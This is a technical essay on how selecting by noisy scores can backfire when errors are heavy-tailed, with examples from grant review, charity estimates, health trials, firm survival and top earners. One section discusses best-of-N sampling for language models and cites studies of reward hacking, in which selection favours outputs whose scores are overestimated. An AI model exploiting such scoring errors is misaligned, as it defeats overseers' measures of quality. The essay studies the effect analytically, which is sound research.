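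Threshold selection reaches its best result earlier, because the survivors include every proposal with an even higher score.

| Cut-off | Share of proposals kept | Share of survivors with a faulty review | Expected value of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.2% | 5% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 19% | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.58% | 60% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.33% | 94% | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.28% | 99.6% | 0.13 |

Keeping the top 2% of proposals gives an expected value of about 1.45. Keeping only the top 0.28% gives 0.13, so being about seven times as selective loses nine tenths of the gain. A foundation with a thousand applicants could easily make this mistake by funding three proposals instead of twenty.

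Raising the cut-off helps as long as the proposals right at the cut-off are worth less, on average, than those above it. In this example, the two averages are equal at a cut-off of about 2.9. If the foundation raises the cut-off further, it rejects proposals that are worth more, on average, than the ones it keeps.

The foundation could do better by also rejecting the highest scores. Proposals that score between 3 and 5 have an expected value of 1.67, compared with 0.27 for those above 5. But about 6% of the proposals above 5 had an ordinary review, and their average value is 2.7, higher than that of any other group the foundation could pick out. As with heavy-tailed errors, a second review of the few proposals above 5 would identify most of the good ones.

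### The log-convexity test

When true value is normal, the distribution of scores shows where the expected value falls. Tweedie's formula gives the expected value when the noise is normal. As Hansen and Tong (2026), in *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating*, emphasise, only one of the two parts has to be normal, and the other can have any distribution. If $V$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_V^2$, swapping the roles of value and noise gives

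$$E[V\mid U=t]=-\sigma_V^2\,(\log f_U)'(t).$$

Datta and Polson (2025), in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula*, credit a general version of this formula to a 1991 paper by Polson.

In the formula, the expected value at a score is proportional to how steeply the log density of scores falls there. In the example, scores thin out quickly around 4, where nearly all of them come from ordinary reviews. Around 7, the remaining scores come from faulty reviews and are spread almost evenly, so the log density is nearly flat and the expected value is close to zero. The result for Cauchy errors follows from the same formula. Their density eventually falls like $t^{-2}$, so the expected value falls like $2/t$. Hansen and Tong likewise note that the expected size of a normal part comes back down when the other part is Cauchy.

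Differentiating once more gives the test in the note by Cunningham:

$$\frac{d}{dt}E[V\mid U=t]=-\sigma_V^2\,(\log f_U)''(t).$$

The expected value falls exactly where $\log f_U$ is convex. On a histogram of scores with a logarithmic vertical axis, this is where the downward curve becomes less steep. In the example, this happens between scores of 4.3 and 7.5.

The slope can also be written in terms of uncertainty. With normal noise, the slope of expected value is $\mathrm{Var}(V\mid U=t)/\sigma_X^2$. With normal value, the same result gives the slope of expected luck as $\mathrm{Var}(V\mid U=t)/\sigma_V^2$, because value and luck have the same variance once their sum is known. The two slopes add up to 1, so

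$$\frac{d}{dt}E[V\mid U=t]=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V\mid U=t)}{\sigma_V^2}.$$

A higher score therefore lowers the expected value exactly where seeing the score leaves the foundation less certain about the proposal's value than before. At a score of 5, the variance is 2.13, so the expected value falls at a rate of 1.13 per point.

Cunningham lists a second way for a higher score to be bad news, in which the noise is normal and the expected value of the other part falls. He gives the condition for it as

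$$(\log f_U)''(t)<-\frac{1}{\sigma_X^2}.$$

If all the noise is normal, the expected value can't fall as the score rises. Its slope is the variance of the value given the score, divided by $\sigma_X^2$, which is never negative. Datta and Polson also note that normal noise rules out such a fall. Adding an independent quantity to normal noise can't make the log density curve downwards more sharply than that of the noise alone.

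To use the test, the foundation has to know whether value or noise is normal. Where the histogram is log-convex, expected value falls as the score rises if value is normal, but if noise is normal, expected luck falls and expected value rises by more than a point for each extra point of score. A histogram with a long upper tail could come from mostly ordinary proposals, a few of which were scored far too high, or from accurate reviews of a few extraordinary proposals.

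The test also needs a lot of data. In the example, only about one proposal in 450 scores between 4.3 and 7.5, so the foundation would need thousands of past ratings to see the bend. It would then have to smooth the histogram without creating false bends. One common smoothing method fits a polynomial to the log density. Datta and Polson prove that when one part is normal, the true log density can't be a polynomial of degree three or higher. Such a polynomial either rises without limit at one end, which no log density can do, or falls faster than any normal tail, which is impossible for a sum with a normal part. Such a fit may still be accurate where there are many scores, but its shape at the extremes is unreliable.

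### Uniform value and power-law noise

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and value among the selected proposals turns negative when value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise has a power-law density, proportional to $x^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>3$. In their plot, the expected value rises and then reverts to the average, while the correlation starts close to 1, falls below zero, and then returns to zero. Their third theorem describes this last stage, in which the foundation keeps only a small fraction $\alpha$ of proposals. The correlation is then negative, and its magnitude shrinks in proportion to $\alpha^{1/(\beta-1)}$.

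The correlation turns negative because large power-law errors tend to exceed a higher level by a wider margin. If $\beta$ is 3.5, errors above a high level $x$ average $1.67x$. At a cut-off of 10, a worthless proposal needs an error of at least 10 to pass, so those that pass score 16.7 on average. A proposal worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, so those that pass have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16. Among the proposals that pass, better ones therefore tend to have lower scores. With exponential noise, both groups would pass by the same margin on average, and the correlation would be zero. With normal noise, worthless proposals pass by smaller margins on average than good ones, and the correlation stays positive.

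A negative correlation doesn't mean that the selected proposals are bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's fourth theorem concerns a cut-off equal to the score of a perfect proposal with the smallest possible error. As the noise becomes small relative to value, the correlation at this cut-off approaches

$$-\sqrt{\frac{\beta-3}{2(\beta-2)}}\ \text{ if }\beta<4,\qquad -\frac{1}{\beta-2}\ \text{ if }\beta>4.$$

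This is −0.41 for $\beta=3.5$ and close to −0.5 when $\beta$ is near 4. Yet the expected value of the survivors at the same cut-off approaches 1, the highest possible. Nearly all the survivors are excellent, and the few poor ones tend to have the highest scores because only very large errors could carry them over the cut-off. A foundation in this position has selected very well, but it should not raise the cut-off much further, because a growing share of the survivors would then have very large errors.

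The second rise in expected value in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results for lognormal noise can't last, and is most likely a rounding error. They computed the noise's tail function by subtracting a number close to 1/2 from 1/2. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so a tail probability of $10^{-17}$ comes out as exactly zero. Worthless proposals need the largest errors to pass, so their computed chances of passing reach zero first. Only better proposals then remain in the calculation, and the computed expected value rises towards 1. They checked their result by replacing the uniform distribution with a grid of 10,000 values, which gave similar curves, but this check would not reveal the error if it used the same formula for the tail.

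El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give an example in which a single wrong assumption leads to a few enormous errors. A simulated recommendation algorithm learns a user's taste from feedback, while the content it recommends gradually changes that taste. The score is the user's satisfaction in a simulation that underestimates how habit-forming the content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the correlation between score and true satisfaction was 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any setting was 56,539. The errors depend on the setting, so the theorems for independent noise don't apply, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the example as compelling evidence about practice.

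### Health trials and charity estimates

People who compare charities have met the same problem when an estimate looks too good to be true. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) treats the true value of an action as normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose someone claims that an action is worth $X$, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of $X$ too. The expected value is then

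$$\frac{X}{X^2+1}.$$

The expected value peaks at 0.5 for a claim of 1, then falls to 0.10 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, uses this as an answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens an absurdly large harm to anyone who refuses. This fall depends on assuming that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If a precise method produced the claim of 10, the expected value would be close to 10.

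Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, derives a similar fall without assuming that larger claims are less precise. He imagines randomised trials of health interventions whose true quality is standard normal. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half, but the reader doesn't know which trials are which. A high result is then evidence that the trial was noisy. The expected quality rises to a peak of 0.64 at a result of 2.5, falls to 0.52 at 4.5, and passes the earlier peak at about 6.4.

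The second rise matters more here than in the example with faulty reviews, because about 1% of trials have results above 6.4. This rise disappears when Neyman replaces the two noise levels with a lognormal distribution. Most trials then have a standard deviation between 1 and 3, but the standard deviation has no upper limit, so the errors as a whole are heavy-tailed. The most convincing result is about 2.8, and Neyman remarks that researchers with rational readers should hope for results that are good but not very good. That result implies an expected quality of 0.57, better than 72% of interventions, and no result could persuade a reader that an intervention is probably in the top quarter.

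In the comments, Karthik Tadepalli objected that Neyman had the tails reversed. A trial averages over many participants, so the central limit theorem makes its sampling error approximately normal, and a larger trial has a smaller error. But the quality of interventions has a fat tail. If the best intervention is ten standard deviations better than average, normal noise of ordinary size barely affects the estimate of its quality.

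Neyman replied that his lognormal distribution describes a reader's uncertainty about the standard error, rather than the sampling error itself. Each trial may have normal noise of some definite size, but a reader who doesn't know that size has to average over the possible sizes. He agreed that one can estimate the standard error of a well-run experiment, but thought real studies are rarely that clean. Tadepalli doubted that the noisiest trials could be orders of magnitude noisier than average ones.

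Another commenter, Joshua Blake, asked whether the noise might act on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli answered that the central limit theorem applies to the measured effect itself, not to its logarithm. That is right for a single trial, but many charity estimates multiply several uncertain figures, so their errors multiply too. Even then, a higher estimate always implies a higher expected value if the true value and the error factor are both lognormal, because taking logarithms gives the case of normal value and normal noise.

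Tadepalli is right about sampling error. If it is normal and its size is known, a better result never implies lower expected quality, whatever the distribution of quality. But the central limit theorem applies only to errors that average out across participants. If a programmer records the wrong outcome or the treatment group gets the wrong drug, the mistake affects the whole study, and adding participants doesn't reduce it.

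Measurements of the same quantity by different scientists suggest that such mistakes are common. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. If errors were normal and scientists stated their uncertainties correctly, two measurements would differ by at least five standard errors less than once in a million comparisons. Such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common. The differences fitted Student's $t$ distributions, often with tails almost as heavy as the Cauchy's. Some of the differences in medicine may be real, because studies enrol different patients, but that explanation is much weaker for measurements of a particle's properties.

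Cunningham applies the same reply to online experiments. He accepts that true effects are fat-tailed and sampling error is normal, but adds that mistakes in implementing a test are another source of noise, with an even fatter tail. He finds a measured gain of 2%, give or take 1%, very persuasive. If a test with the same margin of error shows a gain of 50%, he concludes that someone probably set it up incorrectly.

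A fatter tail of errors isn't quite enough to give a larger measured gain a lower expected value than a smaller one. Suppose a broken test has no true effect on average. A measured gain of 50% then has a lower expected value than a real gain of 2% only if more than 96% of such results come from broken tests. This is easy to believe at Bing, where the largest measured gain in 1,466 experiments was about 1.5%. But if the power law fitted to Bing's effects, with an exponent of 1.15, continued without limit, the expected value could return to the average only if the errors had an exponent below 0.15, which is implausibly heavy. A better reason to distrust the 50% result is that a broken counter can report almost any number, while true effects have a ceiling, since a change to a search engine can't fix more failed searches than there are.

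## How strict selection must be before the limits describe it

Recovery, plateau and reversion describe what happens as the cut-off rises without end. A foundation that funds the best of 100 proposals stops after about 7 bits of selection, and it can't learn from a limit theorem whether that is too strict. The reversion theorem holds both for a score that is already misleading when used to pick the best of 50 proposals and for one that works well until only one proposal in a trillion survives. The foundation has to know how often large errors occur to tell these cases apart.

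### When the curve turns

As a rule of thumb, the expected value stops rising when the fraction selected is about as small as the probability that a large error alone produces a score high enough to be selected. Suppose value and ordinary error are both standard normal, but one review in a million contains an error so large that the proposal is selected regardless of its value.

| Number of proposals | Bits | Chance that at least one has the large error | Winner's expected value |
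|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 1% | 2.70 |
| 100,000 | 17 | 10% | 2.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 63% | 1.27 |
| 10,000,000 | 23 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Errors that occur once in a million proposals rarely affect which of a thousand proposals is selected, however large the errors are. The best number of proposals to select from here is about 50,000, well short of a million.

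A short calculation shows what "comparable" means. Let $A(t)$ be the share of all proposals that pass a cut-off $t$ with an ordinary error, and let $m(t)$ be their average value. Let $B(t)$ be the share that pass because of a large error alone, with an average value of 0. Then

$$E[V\mid U\ge t]\approx m\,\frac{A}{A+B},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{B}{A+B}=\frac{m'/m}{-(\ln A/B)'}.$$

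The left side is the share of survivors who were selected because of a large error. If value and ordinary error are normal and $B$ hardly changes with the cut-off, the right side is $1-z/h(z)$, where $z$ is the cut-off in standard deviations of the ordinary scores and $h$ is the normal hazard rate. The right side is 16% at two standard deviations, 9% at three and 5% at four, so the curve turns while most survivors are still good. In the earlier example with 1% faulty reviews, about one survivor in six had a faulty review at the best cut-off.

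For language models that choose the best-scoring of $n$ answers, Gui and colleagues similarly conclude that the point in the score's upper tail where things go wrong determines how many samples it takes for the choice to get worse. The winner of $n$ falls in the top $1/n$ of the population about 63% of the time, but in the top $1/(100n)$ only 1% of the time, so a fault confined to that smaller group rarely affects the choice. On real model outputs, they found such faults mostly in code generation. Limiting the number of samples accordingly improved results on held-out data.

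### A quick turn and a slow return

The curve can turn far from where the limit becomes a good description. Suppose the noise has density $e^{-2\sqrt{|x|}}$, and the density of value falls like $e^{-|v|^{0.8}}$ away from zero, with a smoothed peak. Both have mean zero, and the standard deviation is 2.7 for noise and 2.0 for value. The reversion theorem applies to this pair. The two exponents are equal at about 10, and beyond that the noise exponent is smaller by a growing margin.

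| Cut-off | Share kept | Bits | Expected value of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 19 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1 in 57 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,350 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1 in 180,000 | 17 | 0.6 |
| 150 | 1 in 3.4 billion | 32 | 0.3 |

The expected value peaks at a cut-off of about 8. Errors alone would put 1.2% of proposals above that cut-off, and 1.8% actually pass, so the working rule gives the right location for the peak.

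Value returns to the average much more slowly. At a cut-off of 150, only about 3 proposals in 10 billion qualify, and they are still worth 0.3 more than the average proposal. By the earlier approximation $r(t)\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$, with a hazard rate of $1/(\sqrt t+\tfrac12)$, the foundation would need about 110 bits of selection for the gain to fall to 0.1. The foundation cannot select strictly enough to reach the theorem's limit, but selecting too strictly starts to do harm at 6 bits.

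### Where El-Mhamdi and Hoang find trouble

For uniform value and power-law noise, the fourth theorem of El-Mhamdi and Hoang places a clearly negative correlation between score and value at a selection fraction of the order of $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to that of value. (The constant they print, $\sqrt{(\beta-1)/(\beta-3)}$, appears to be upside down and to lack a factor of $\sqrt{12}$. Integrating directly gives a fraction of $\varepsilon\sqrt{(\beta-3)/(12(\beta-1))}$.)

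The expected value also peaks at a fraction of this order, but it barely falls at first as selection tightens further. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon=1/256$, it peaks when the foundation keeps about one proposal in 870. It is still 0.99 at one in 40,000, and it loses most of its gain only by about one in 64 million. That last fraction is the probability that an error alone exceeds 1, the whole range of value. It is of order $\varepsilon^{\beta-1}$, and it matters far more to a foundation than the fraction at the peak.

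When value follows a power law too, excellent proposals can reach very high scores without luck, so selection must be stricter before errors dominate the top scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case where value has the tail $t^{-6}$ and noise has a tail exponent of 2.5. They report a strong Goodhart effect only at about 22 bits, although $\varepsilon$ is again supposed to be 1/256, or 8 bits.

The working rule reproduces the paper's 22 bits, but only with a noisier score than the paper states. The paper's formula for the smallest possible error, $\eta$, inverts the ratio between the two distributions. It gives $\eta=0.024$, which makes the noise's standard deviation about a seventh of value's. The tails $t^{-6}$ and $(\eta/t)^{2.5}$ then cross at a score of about 14.5, which one proposal in 4.6 million exceeds, equivalent to 22 bits of selection. With the stated ratio of 1/256 between the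 standard deviations, the tails would not cross until about 44 bits.

### Should one stop at the top half?

From their results on power-law noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a practical suggestion. If the correlation between score and value in the whole population is $\rho$, it may be counter-productive to keep a smaller fraction than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, they put this at 49%. At 0.99 it is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few employers or foundations have scores that good, so most selection in practice would fail the rule.

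The next table tests the rule at a correlation of 0.9, both for normal value with normal noise and for uniform value with the power-law noise from their plot. The normal column is in standard deviations above average. In the uniform column, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

| Share kept | Normal value and noise | Uniform value, power-law noise |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.90 |
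| 1% | 2.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 3.03 | 0.63 |

With normal noise, a foundation that kept the top 49% would give up more than two thirds of what it could gain by keeping the top 1%. With power-law noise there is a best share to keep, as the rule implies, but it is about 10%, and even keeping the top 1% is slightly better than keeping the top 49%. The rule gives the right order of magnitude for the case it was derived from, but it leads to too little selection.

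El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether the suggestion is robust and point out that someone who cannot observe true value cannot calculate $\rho$ either. A more basic difficulty, which arose with faulty reviews, is that both columns have the same correlation although their best cut-offs are far apart.

### How slowly one large component takes over

For some common heavy-tailed distributions, the principle of a single big jump poorly describes every score a foundation will see.

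Lin (2010), in *Second order subexponential distributions with finite mean*, works out the size of the error. For two independent copies of a variable with mean $\mu$ and hazard rate $r$, the result amounts to

$$\Pr(X_1+X_2>t)\approx 2\Pr(X>t)\,\big(1+\mu\,r(t)\big).$$

The correction arises because the smaller component contributes $\mu$ on average, so the larger one only has to reach about $t-\mu$. Lin shows that this holds for Pareto, lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull distributions. The hazard rate is about $\alpha/t$ for the Pareto, $\ln t/(\sigma^2t)$ for the lognormal and $\beta t^{\beta-1}$ for a Weibull with tail $e^{-t^\beta}$. The next table gives the level at which the correction falls to 1%.

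| Tail of each component | Level where the correction is 1% | Bits of selection to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, $t^{-2}$ | 400 | 16 |
| Standard lognormal | 1,190 | 39 |
| Weibull, $e^{-\sqrt t}$ | 10,000 | 143 |

At 13 bits, the true probability for the Weibull is still 15% higher than the single-jump approximation. Taimre and Laub (2018), in *Rare tail approximation using asymptotics and $L^1$ polar coordinates*, plot a similar case in which a standard lognormal variable is added to one with a slightly lighter tail. In that case, the approximation comes within 1% only for probabilities below about $10^{-10}$, or 33 bits. They remark that at such probabilities, errors in the choice of model would matter more than errors in the calculation.

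Dependence can make convergence far slower without changing the limit. *Asymptotics of sums of lognormal random variables with Gaussian copula* (Asmussen and Rojas-Nandayapa, 2008) proves that sums of correlated lognormal variables have the same limiting tail as sums of independent ones. *Accurate Computation of the Distribution of Sums of Dependent Log-Normals* (Botev, Salomone and Mackinlay, 2017) gives an example with ten lognormals whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum exceeds 15 with a probability of about 1.2%, whereas the single-jump formula gives $10^{-26}$. The formula becomes useful only for probabilities below about $10^{-233}$, or 774 bits.

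The single-jump formula can also be inaccurate for independent lognormals when they are narrow. Botev and colleagues estimate that the sum of 30 independent lognormals of the same width exceeds 90 with probability $1.5\times10^{-58}$, while the formula gives about $3\times10^{-71}$. Such variables are heavy-tailed by definition, but at any practical level of selection their sums behave much more like sums of light-tailed variables.

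### Scores with a ceiling

Real scores also have a maximum. A rating form may stop at 10, and a computer can store only numbers up to a certain size. If the noise has a maximum too, the mathematical limit is recovery, even if the noise follows a power law over a wide range.

Suppose half of all proposals are worth 0 and half are worth 2, and errors have the Pareto tail $t^{-2}$ but never exceed 1,000. The expected value of the selected proposals rises from 1 with no cut-off to 1.80 at a cut-off of 3, then falls to 1.02 at 100 and 1.005 at 500. It rises to 2 just above 1,000, because only good proposals can score that high. Only one proposal in 500 million does, so a foundation would see the early rise and much of the fall but never the limit.

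A ceiling on the score itself limits how strict selection can be. If 2% of proposals receive the highest possible rating, a foundation that wants only the top 0.1% has to choose at random among them, so funding fewer than 2% neither helps nor harms. If the foundation can place the ceiling near the best cut-off, the expected value stays near its peak instead of falling as selection gets stricter. In the example with 1% faulty reviews, recording every score above 3 as a 3 would hold the expected value at 1.45, however few proposals the foundation funded.

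In both cases, the middle of the curve determines the outcome. Its shape depends on moderately rare errors, which a foundation can study.

### How many bits people use now

Developers who sample many outputs from an AI model and keep the one with the best score usually apply only a few bits of selection. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports results for up to 64 samples, or 6 bits, on a task where a model writes code and a computer checks whether it is correct and faster than a baseline. The success rate rose from 53% with one sample to 98% with eight and 99.9% with 16, so the last two bits, from 16 to 64 samples, added almost nothing. This score has little error because the computer runs the code.

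In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a second model scores up to 75 candidate actions for a robot, which allows at most 6.2 bits of selection. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favored actions with overestimated scores. Choosing an action at random, with better odds for higher scores, helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for every type of error. An error that occurs once in a million candidates would affect only about one in 13,000 choices among 75, so large errors must have been common in these scores.

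Some projects sample far more. AlphaCode, cited in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), generated programs on a large scale and then filtered them by behaviour. But the number of samples overstates how strict the selection is if many of them are near-copies. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, therefore calculate an "effective number of samples" for each run and conclude that extra samples soon stop helping.

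Yano and colleagues propose a way to estimate the turning point from the scores alone. Suppose right answers have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The best score among $n$ draws grows roughly like $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Setting the two maxima equal gives

$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

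In practice people don't know which answers are right, so they fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treat the one with the higher mean as the distribution of the right answers' scores.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the difference in spread, because that difference is squared inside an exponential. If the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1, then $n^\star$ is 7 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 3,000 when it is 1.25, and $5\times10^{21}$ when it is 1.1.

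Accuracy can also peak well before $n^\star$, which Yano and colleagues say marks where the wrong answers catch up, not where accuracy is highest. In the middle case, if half of all answers are right, accuracy peaks at about 75% when one answer in 17 survives. At $n^\star$, when one in 3,000 survives, accuracy has fallen to 62%, and about half of the gain from selection is gone.

Searching for the peak directly is easier if there is only one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the true reward has at most one turning point as the number of samples grows. This can fail if quality changes direction more than once as the score rises. Suppose answers with scores in the top 10% are good and the rest are bad, except that answers between the top 0.1% and the top one in a million are also bad. The highest-scoring of 30 answers is then good 93% of the time,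 the highest-scoring of 30,000 is good 3% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 million is almost always good.

Checking for rare errors takes many more samples than selecting does. If someone picks the best of 75 candidates and wants large errors to determine at most 5% of the choices, such errors must occur in fewer than one candidate in 1,500. To be 95% confident of that, they would have to check about 4,500 randomly chosen candidates and find no large errors.

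## Successful firms and top earners: telling skill from luck

*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that an industry's younger surviving firms can be better examples to imitate than its oldest. This is surprising because unprofitable firms tend to close, so the oldest firms have survived many rounds of selection. In the paper's model, a firm's performance is the sum of its skill (true value) and its luck (noise).

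They simulate 50 firms. Each has an even chance of high skill, which adds 1 to its performance, or low skill, which adds nothing. A firm draws its luck once, when it is founded, and keeps it. In every period the worst-performing 10% of firms close and new ones replace them. If luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck follows a Cauchy distribution (Student's $t$ with one degree of freedom), the share first rises and then falls back towards 50%. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

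The same thing happens when firms that close are not replaced. The next table follows one very large group of firms in which the worst 10% of those remaining shut down each period. The last column is for firms that draw new luck every period.

| Periods survived | Firms left | Skilled, lasting normal luck | Skilled, lasting Cauchy luck | Skilled, new Cauchy luck each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
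| 10 | 35% | 75% | 67% | 58% |
| 20 | 12% | 86% | 59% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% | 50% | 87% |

### Which firms fail next

With lasting luck, surviving many periods is the same as passing one very high cut-off. Suppose the cut-off has reached $c$ and rises slightly. The unskilled firms that fail have luck of about $c$, and the skilled firms that fail, about $c-1$. The failure rate among the remaining unskilled firms is therefore proportional to $r(c)$, the hazard rate of luck at $c$, and the rate among the remaining skilled firms is proportional to $r(c-1)$.

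Denrell and colleagues' second theorem follows from this comparison. The first round of selection always raises the share of skilled firms. If the hazard rate always increases, every later round raises that share too. If the hazard rate decreases, at least beyond some point, the share eventually falls. If the hazard rate becomes constant, as it does for Laplace luck, the share stops changing.

Under Cauchy luck, most unskilled firms close early. The few that remain were lucky enough to be far above the cut-off, while many skilled firms with only moderate luck are still close to it. As the cut-off rises, skilled firms therefore start to fail at a higher rate.

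The third theorem says that survival becomes uninformative in the limit if and only if luck is long-tailed. The proof is one line of algebra. Since half of all firms are skilled,

$$\Pr(\text{skilled}\mid U>c)=\frac{1}{1+\Pr(X>c)/\Pr(X>c-1)},$$

and this tends to one half exactly when the ratio of the two tail probabilities tends to 1. (The definition of a long tail requires this for every fixed distance, but applying a shift of 1 repeatedly covers the others.) Denrell and colleagues add that a long tail makes the hazard rate decline eventually. That is true of the usual examples, but a hazard rate can also shrink to zero in waves, and the share of skilled firms then wobbles on its way to 50%.

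When they simulate normally distributed skill with Cauchy luck, average skill again rises and then falls. They conjecture that average skill would keep rising if skill and luck both had decreasing hazard rates, but the general reversion theorem contradicts this. For example, if skill has the Pareto tail $t^{-3}$ and luck has the tail $t^{-1.5}$, both hazard rates decrease, but the survivors' expected skill returns to the average.

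### When luck does not last

Denrell and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if firms draw new luck in every period, selection raises the share of skilled firms each time, for any continuous distribution of luck. A skilled firm needs less luck than an unskilled one to pass any cut-off, and the luck that helped unskilled firms survive earlier periods does not carry over.

When luck is redrawn each period, the result in the table is worse than with lasting luck after 10 periods but much better after 50. Each round removes only the worst tenth, which is a weak test of skill when luck is Cauchy, but 50 independent tests of this kind reveal far more about skill than a single extreme test.

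Real luck usually lies somewhere between the two cases. In one variant, performance carries over from one period to the next, and each period adds new luck. The share of skilled firms still eventually falls if enough firms close each period. With 35% of firms closing, the share also falls when only 90% of performance carries over, but it levels off when 80% does. But in these variants skill counts only once, as a head start at founding. If a skilled firm gained an extra point every period, its advantage would accumulate, and long survival would be better evidence of skill.

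The decline also requires the standard for survival to rise, because the share of skilled firms never falls if every firm that breaks even can stay in business. Luck must be able to outweigh skill, too. Denrell and colleagues point out that no amount of luck will let someone who usually runs 100 metres in 15 seconds finish in under 10. They expect their result to apply where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, since early popularity gained by chance can then decide which firm dominates the industry.

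Older firms patent more, but other firms eventually cite their new patents less. The usual explanation is that old firms' knowledge goes out of date. Denrell and colleagues suggest, as an idea to test, that selection could produce the same pattern without any firm changing if old firms owe their survival and research budgets to early luck.

### Success that feeds on itself

An earlier paper by Denrell and Liu (2012), *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, presents two models in which the top performers can be less skilled on average than those just below them. In the first, this happens when each success in a series of trials makes the next much more likely, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. In the second, random noise in performance has a similar effect.

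Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post about later research, explains both results by the fact that moderately skilled people are much more common than extremely skilled ones, so the lucky ones among them fill the top ranks. But this also happens when skill and luck are normally distributed, and expected skill then keeps rising with performance. For expected skill to fall at the top, extreme performance must also indicate unreliability, as in the paper's title.

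Suppose everyone has 50 trials. Half of all people, the skilled, have a 70% chance of success in each trial, and the rest have a 50% chance. For 90% of people, the trials are independent. For the other 10%, feedback is so strong that the remaining 49 trials all repeat the first result.

| Successes out of 50 | Chance that the person is skilled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.02% |
| 30 | 47% |
| 35 | 98% |
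| 40 | 99.98% |
| 50 | 58% |

A perfect record almost certainly belongs to someone whose first success repeated itself, so it is no stronger evidence of skill than a single success. Forty successes can only come from independent trials. For the same reason, a person who fails every time is far more likely to be skilled than one who succeeds 20 times.

The number of successes is always between 0 and 50, so the errors can't be heavy-tailed as they were for the firms with Cauchy luck. The errors also depend on skill, so the theorems for independent additive noise don't apply. With full feedback, everyone ends up with either 0 or 50 successes, which is 35 below or 15 above the expected number for a skilled person and 25 below or above it for an unskilled person. The most similar case is Neyman's example of health trials, in which a very high result suggests that the trial was imprecise.

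Denrell and Liu's own test is whether people can reach an extreme performance through skill alone or also need luck. In the example, a skilled person without feedback has about a one in 55 million chance of a perfect record. If skilled people instead succeeded in 99% of trials, more than half of them would have perfect records, and 93% of people with perfect records would be skilled.

### Test scores of top earners

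Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, looked for a similar pattern in wages. They used Swedish registers to compare about 59,000 men's scores on a cognitive test for military service with their average wages between the ages of 35 and 45. Ability rises strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it levels off at about one standard deviation above average, and the top 1% of earners score slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige shows a weaker plateau. According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to cognitive ability.

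Even if cognitive test scores level off among top earners, skill more broadly may not. The University of Amsterdam (2023) says that luck probably plays a major role at the top, but notes that the study covers only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden. Other abilities also raise earnings. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) finds that extraverts do worse in education but still do well in the labour market. So if something other than cognitive ability separates the highest earners from other high earners, it could be another skill, family background or luck.

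The larger problem is that neighbouring countries show no plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the comparison with Finnish men of the same ages, including 336,000 with complete records. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar up to the 90th percentile of earnings. Above it, the Swedish curve is flat and the Finnish one gets steeper. The share of men with the highest possible test score rises to 29% in the top percentile of Finnish earners, but in Sweden it falls steeply above the 97th percentile. Scores on a separate Finnish test of non-cognitive traits, such as self-confidence, produce a curve with the same shape as the cognitive one.

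Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg later compared Finland and Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top percentile of earners scores one standard deviation higher than median earners. Almost no top earners have very low scores, although some men with high scores earn very little.

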